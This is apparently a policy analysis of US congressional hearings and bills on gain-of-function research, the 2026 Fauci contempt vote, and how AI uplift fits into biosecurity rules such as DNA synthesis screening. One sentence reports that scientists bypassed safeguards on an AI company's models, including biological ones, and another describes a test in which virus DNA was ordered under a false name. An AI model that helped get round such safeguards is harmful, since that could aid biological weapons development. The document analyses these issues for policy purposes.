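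Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University, a former commander of the Army's high-containment laboratory, supported the Biden administration's 2024 policy but thought it still needed a legal mandate, money and wider coverage of privately funded work. He also wanted an independent authority, and said proposing one was not a condemnation of science. He added that most university research would never come near the category that needed special review.

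Wolinetz, the former NIH official, also supported the 2024 policy but worried about rigid laws and vague definitions, noting that scientists often use "high risk" as praise. She was more concerned about laboratories abroad than American ones, and proposed a system for reporting accidents without punishment, like the one airlines use. Late in the hearing, she told Paul she was glad to discuss making the review process independent at an earlier stage.

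Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for an independent board without relying on any claim about COVID-19's origin. With the FBI's approval, his team had used a false name to order DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. No law required the companies to check orders. Esvelt blamed such gaps partly on the lack of a single body in charge of biosafety and biosecurity, and partly on agencies regulating their own research. He wanted the board to include members of the public and to help decide when scientists should withhold dangerous findings.

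Peters asked the witnesses what the 2024 policy had left out, whether Congress could define high-risk research clearly, and what benefits such research had produced. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, spent his time on the "Proximal Origin" paper. He accused Wolinetz, who had been chief of staff to NIH's director, Francis Collins, of helping to mislead and censor the public, and repeatedly asked whether she regretted it. She replied that neither anyone at NIH nor the paper had ever ruled out an escape from a laboratory. Her description of the paper was too generous, because "Proximal Origin" dismissed every laboratory scenario. Hawley was also wrong to say that the intelligence agencies had been concluding at the time that a leak was likely, since they were divided.

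Paul opened by describing a "vast COVID cover-up," then told the committee that people "do not need to be convinced" of a lab leak to see the need for oversight, arguing that the possibility alone was reason enough to act. Later he asked Wolinetz whether the Wuhan experiments should have gone to the P3CO review group. When she said she did not know enough about the research to judge, he told her he would not consider her for any board.

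Paul also complained that there was not "one scrap of paper" showing that officials had discussed whether the Wuhan work was gain-of-function research. Yet he closed the hearing by entering into the record a June 2016 email about a weekly NIAID meeting on such research, whose agenda included Daszak's grant. The email suggests that officials did discuss it. Paul had stronger grounds for complaining that NIH refused to give Congress the minutes, and the other three witnesses agreed that the agency should be more open. He then invited scientists to suggest changes to his bill, saying that nothing in it was "set in stone."

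### Fauci and the contempt vote

Two years later, with Paul as chairman, the committee returned to Fauci, who appeared on July 29, 2026. He declined more than 100 times to answer questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. In his opening statement, he accused Paul of an "obvious obsession with calling for my prosecution" (Greene, 2026, *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*).

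The legal dispute was about the pardon President Biden had given Fauci before leaving office, which covered any federal offenses between January 1, 2014, and January 19, 2025. Paul argued that Fauci had no right to stay silent about past conduct for which he could not be prosecuted. But the pardon did not cover anything Fauci might say in 2026, and Republicans had themselves pointed out that he could be charged with perjury for a false answer. Barbara McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, thought this risk made his refusal proper. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, said the courts had not really settled how a pardon affects the right to stay silent.

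On August 6 the committee voted 8–7, along party lines, to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. Contempt is punishable by up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, and only the Justice Department can prosecute it. A committee's resolution normally goes to the full Senate before it reaches the department, but the Senate did not vote on this one, which would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Paul said he would deliver it to the department himself. Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) reported that it would go straight to the president of the Senate, the US vice president, for certification. Donald Sherman, a former Democratic lawyer for the committee, told Greene that skipping the Senate vote left the referral with "absolutely no legal effect" and could undermine any prosecution.

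### Did the inquiries help the bills?

The 2024 Senate hearings probably influenced the bill. Within 11 weeks of the July hearing, the committee approved the narrower text that Paul and Peters had negotiated, without the kind of loose definition Wolinetz had warned about. The timing does not prove that the testimony caused the changes, but the hearing gave both senators public support for an independent board from witnesses who did not all share Paul's view of the pandemic.

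The House inquiry achieved more against EcoHealth than for legislation. It recommended an independent body two months after the Senate committee had endorsed one, and a year later the House companion to Paul's bill had still not advanced. But the subcommittee could not pass a bill itself, and it closed when that Congress ended. Other House committees therefore share responsibility for the lack of progress.

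The 2026 hearing is the clearest example of Congress investigating without legislating. The Act had left the committee almost a year earlier, so the hearing did not take committee time away from it. But the Act needs Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, and the contempt fight set Paul against Peters, his main Democratic partner.

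## Where artificial intelligence entered the argument

Most people who wanted tighter rules at the 2024 hearings worried about accidents and about agencies judging research they funded. A newer argument for restriction concerns AI uplift, the added ability an AI system gives someone to do harm, in this case to make a biological weapon. A senator could vote for Paul's bill because of either the accident argument or the AI argument, but the two rest on different premises and support different rules.

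### Accidents and published findings

The accident argument has two premises. An experiment that enhances a pathogen can infect a laboratory worker and start an outbreak, and an agency that wants the results is a poor judge of whether to run that risk. So someone else should decide, or the government should stop funding the experiments. The lab-leak hypothesis gave this argument its political force. Because the danger lies in the material, the resulting rules concern containment, where the work is done and who approves the grant.

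The AI argument applies even if no pathogen escapes from a lab. Scientists publish what they learn, including which changes made a pathogen worse, and until recently few outsiders had the training to use such a paper. If AI systems can explain the methods and help troubleshoot them, more people could use it, and nobody can take back a published finding. Each dangerous result therefore carries more expected harm than it used to, and the government should pay for fewer of them.

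Part of this reasoning predates chatbots. In his written testimony for the July 2024 hearing, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) argued that thousands of skilled people could already make infectious viruses from commercial DNA and public genome sequences. He told the senators that synthetic DNA had cost a thousand times more in 2005, when federal researchers published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. On this view, cheap DNA had already increased the number of people who could make such viruses, and AI increases it further.

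His examples also show that the information argument fits poorly with the category of gain-of-function research. Publishing a genome does not enhance a virus, and neither does looking for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic. A US Agency for International Development program looked for such viruses for more than a decade, and Esvelt thought it a serious security risk. Some enhancement experiments might endanger laboratory staff, but an attacker would learn very little from them. Anyone who took the AI argument seriously would want to regulate dangerous findings, whatever kind of work produced them.

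### Would it be better to control the models and the DNA?

The evidence suggests that AI models are becoming more capable in biology but does not show how much they would help an attacker. Pannu (2025), a biosecurity researcher, told a House subcommittee that models had improved significantly over two years and were steadily getting better at practical biology tasks, though they did not yet outperform experts on one broad academic exam. Models have advanced a good deal in the year since that comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says that AI can add to a person's knowledge or skills in biology, but cautions that its designs may not work and that someone still has to make and test them.

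Opponents of research restrictions can reply that if AI has created the problem, Congress should regulate AI models and the DNA that an attacker would need. Synthesis screening, which means checking DNA orders and the customers who place them, has a large advantage over a funding ban because it can stop someone from using papers already in print. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. They warned of a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode," according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Screening is convenient for AI companies because most of the work falls on DNA suppliers. But that month Anthropic also proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce catastrophic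 risks and answer to a government agency.

Neither control is reliable on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed safeguards on its models, including biological safeguards. The company did not say they intended harm, so the episode is evidence only that the safeguards can fail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, has warned that current screening tools may miss dangerous sequences designed with AI.

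A funding rule avoids both problems as long as nobody else makes the same finding, but a foreign or private laboratory might. And as AI gets better at design, an attacker will depend less on any particular experiment. The best answer to the point about AI is that models learn from laboratory data, so fewer dangerous results would leave them less to learn from. Wolinetz gave this answer some support at the July hearing, although she was arguing for the research. She said that computer tools were still poor at predicting a virus's behavior from its genes and would improve as scientists studied more viruses.

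The reply is therefore an argument against a general ban on gain-of-function research, but it leaves a case for restricting a few experiments. Screening and model safeguards do more to prevent the misuse of existing knowledge, but funding rules can help where a result would be new and unusually easy to misuse.

### AI in the hearing and the Act

AI cannot explain how the push to restrict gain-of-function research began. The Senate backed Paul's proposal to ban funding for such research in China in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI could still have shaped the Act, which Paul introduced in July 2024, but there is little sign of that in the hearing the next day.

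Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, was the senator who raised AI in the transcript published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. She suggested that AI and virtual modeling might let scientists avoid some of the dangers of working with viruses. The House subcommittee's Republican majority made a similar recommendation that December. Replacing some work on viruses with modeling would reduce the risk of accidents, because a computer model cannot infect anyone, but software that predicts what a mutation will do could help an attacker as well as a vaccine developer.

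The witnesses said little more about AI. Esvelt wanted machine learning experts on an independent board but did not explain what they would do. In *Statement for the Record*, Parker (2024) did not mention AI, though he warned that advanced biotechnology was becoming accessible to people who might intend harm, and asked Congress to put synthesis screening into law.

Wolinetz made the most pointed remark in a single sentence of her written testimony. She wrote that AI was creating extraordinary benefits and evolving biosecurity risks, and was bringing closer the time when "pathogen-based systems for risk identification will be obsolete." A rule based on a list of named organisms may miss one designed on a computer. This criticism applies only partly to the Act, because it combines such a list with a general test that also covers synthetic pathogens.

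At the hearing, Paul based his own case on COVID-19, the Wuhan grant and secrecy at NIH. When the committee approved the bill again a year later, his office quoted him demanding accountability for "grave oversights" that the pandemic had revealed. Congress had been debating AI and biological weapons for two years by then, so he could have included AI in his argument.

The Act does not mention AI either. The U.S. Senate bill reserves no board seat for a machine learning specialist, although the board could set up a panel of outside scientists to advise it. AI could still come under the board's review, because the board would have to consider a project's "information risks" and the bill's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyze biological data.

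Suppose a university applies for a federal grant to train a model that predicts which mutations would help a listed coronavirus spread. Nobody would handle a virus, but the predictions might be misused with little modification, so the board could classify the project as dual use research of concern. The board would also make the final decision on whether a computer model "involves" the pathogen. A company training the same model with its own money would be outside the Act. The Act's reach over computer models is probably accidental, because "bioinformatics" appears in a standard list of biological disciplines. The White House used almost the same list in its 2026 policy, which treats computer work quite differently.

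### The bills on AI and biology

Congress took up AI and biology in separate bills that neither Paul nor Marshall led. In July 2023 Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. It would have required ASPR, the agency that coordinated the P3CO reviews, to assess whether AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons. The same month Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required suppliers to screen DNA orders. In 2024 Markey reserved the right to object to Marshall's moratorium resolution.

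Outside experts helped keep the AI debate focused on DNA. Inglesby, who had complained in 2019 about secret approvals of dangerous experiments, testified to a Senate subcommittee on AI in November 2023 and asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA. Julia Brownley, a California Democrat, also led a letter to the administration about screening from members of both parties and both chambers. A statement her office released with the letter described screening and international harmonization as the next steps in "minimizing AI risks." Companies that sell synthetic DNA, including Twist Bioscience, supported the letter.

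The newer Senate bills keep to this separate track:

- S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against its use to develop biological, chemical and other threats.
- S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for making biological data usable in AI models.
- S. 4363 would have the next national biodefense assessment cover the risks of engineering biology, and consider how to modernize the government's biosafety and biosecurity powers.

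As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none would restrict gain-of-function experiments. All three face the same January 2027 deadline as the gain-of-function bills.

### Where the two arguments met

President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed on May 5, 2025, suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a replacement for the 2024 policy. It also ordered a revision of the federal framework for synthesis screening. The order cites COVID-19 as a warning about research without adequate safeguards. It does not mention AI, but the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens.

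In September 2025, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that reckless experiments overseas had caused the pandemic. He then announced an international effort to use an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Like Rosen, he presented AI as a way to reduce the danger.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which carries out the order, is dated July 20, 2026. Officials released it on July 28, the day before Fauci appeared before Paul's committee. The policy bars federal money for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, more resistant to treatment or able to infect different hosts. The policy also bars funding for life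 sciences research in countries of concern.

Work that could produce one of the seven outcomes goes to a new independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. Experts need not think the outcome likely, but it must be more than a remote technical possibility. Unlike the board in Paul's Act, this body can include government officials, and its recommendations do not bind the funding agency. Its job is also narrower, because it has to establish that a project will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas Paul's board could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it. Each year the new body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work falls outside the rules, so it does not depend entirely on referrals from funding agencies.

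The policy devotes one paragraph to AI. If a scientist plans to make a pathogen designed on a computer, the policy applies as it would to any other experiment. Purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens, is still allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI and biology.

That boundary makes sense if the worry is accidents, since a design on a computer cannot leak and infect people, but it is much harder to defend if the worry is AI uplift, because the design may be what an attacker lacks. The policy does require researchers to consider informational risks, and their safety plans may require them to alert journals before submitting a paper. It also replaces lists of pathogens with definitions based on risk, which partly answers Wolinetz's warning, but these provisions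 apply only to laboratory projects.

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal* on three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and those who fail to do so must be held accountable. None of these principles depends on AI. Bhattacharya had come to the subject through the gain-of-function campaign. *Historic Biosafety Law Advances*, an article he co-wrote in 2024 as a board member of the campaign group Biosafety Now, endorsed Paul's Act.

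### Objections to the policy, and the case for a law

Scientists have long objected to broad definitions, and their objections have some merit against the 2026 policy. Wolinetz testified in 2024 that years of discussion had not produced a definition that covered the risky studies without covering many harmless ones. Her example of useful work was adapting a virus to infect laboratory animals, and changing a pathogen's host range is now one of the policy's seven outcomes. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits, but scientists may not know early in a project whether it qualifies.

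Cost and delay are further problems. Institutions that support research with this potential must set up a review committee of at least five experts, appoint a contact official and train their researchers every year. The policy provides no money for this, and Parker had warned about the 2024 rules that "unfunded mandates often fail." The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance, which is due by January 16, 2027, and the new reviews are working.

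On November 5, 2026, the White House added a policy that addresses the AI argument more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, recipients of federal life sciences funding may now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check the customer and the sequence. NIST will write the standards and tests. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the companies that develop AI models.

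| | Paul's Act | July 2026 policy | November 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a pathogen on a computer | Possibly reviewed, if federally funded | Allowed, unless a country or entity of concern is involved | Not covered |
| Making it in a laboratory with federal money | Needs the board's approval if high-risk | Barred if dangerous; reviewed if potentially dangerous | Covers only the purchase of DNA and machines |
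| Releasing an AI model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The screening policy leaves a gap because a buyer without federal funding could still look for an uncertified supplier. The imaginary customer in Esvelt's 2024 test had no federal grant, and a real attacker probably would not have one either. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had recommended that the White House encourage Congress to clarify its support for extending screening beyond federally funded research and to write the administration's funding requirements into law. Some foreign governments were already considering wider rules. ARI (2026) reported that the European Commission had put screening into a biotechnology bill and that Britain would consider making it mandatory.

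The administration similarly states, in the first footnote of its July policy, that stopping all gain-of-function research by American entities will take further legislation. Laboratories without federal money need not follow the policy, though they may lose future funding if they ignore it. A later president could also withdraw it, just as Trump's order set aside the 2024 policy before its rules took effect. The argument against a statute is that Congress amends laws slowly, while AI and biology are changing fast. Wolinetz had asked for flexible rules for that reason.

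Neither of the main gain-of-function bills would fill these gaps. Paul's Act covers only federally funded research, and Marshall's penalty would not affect an institute that takes no federal grants. Nor would either bill require anyone to screen DNA orders.
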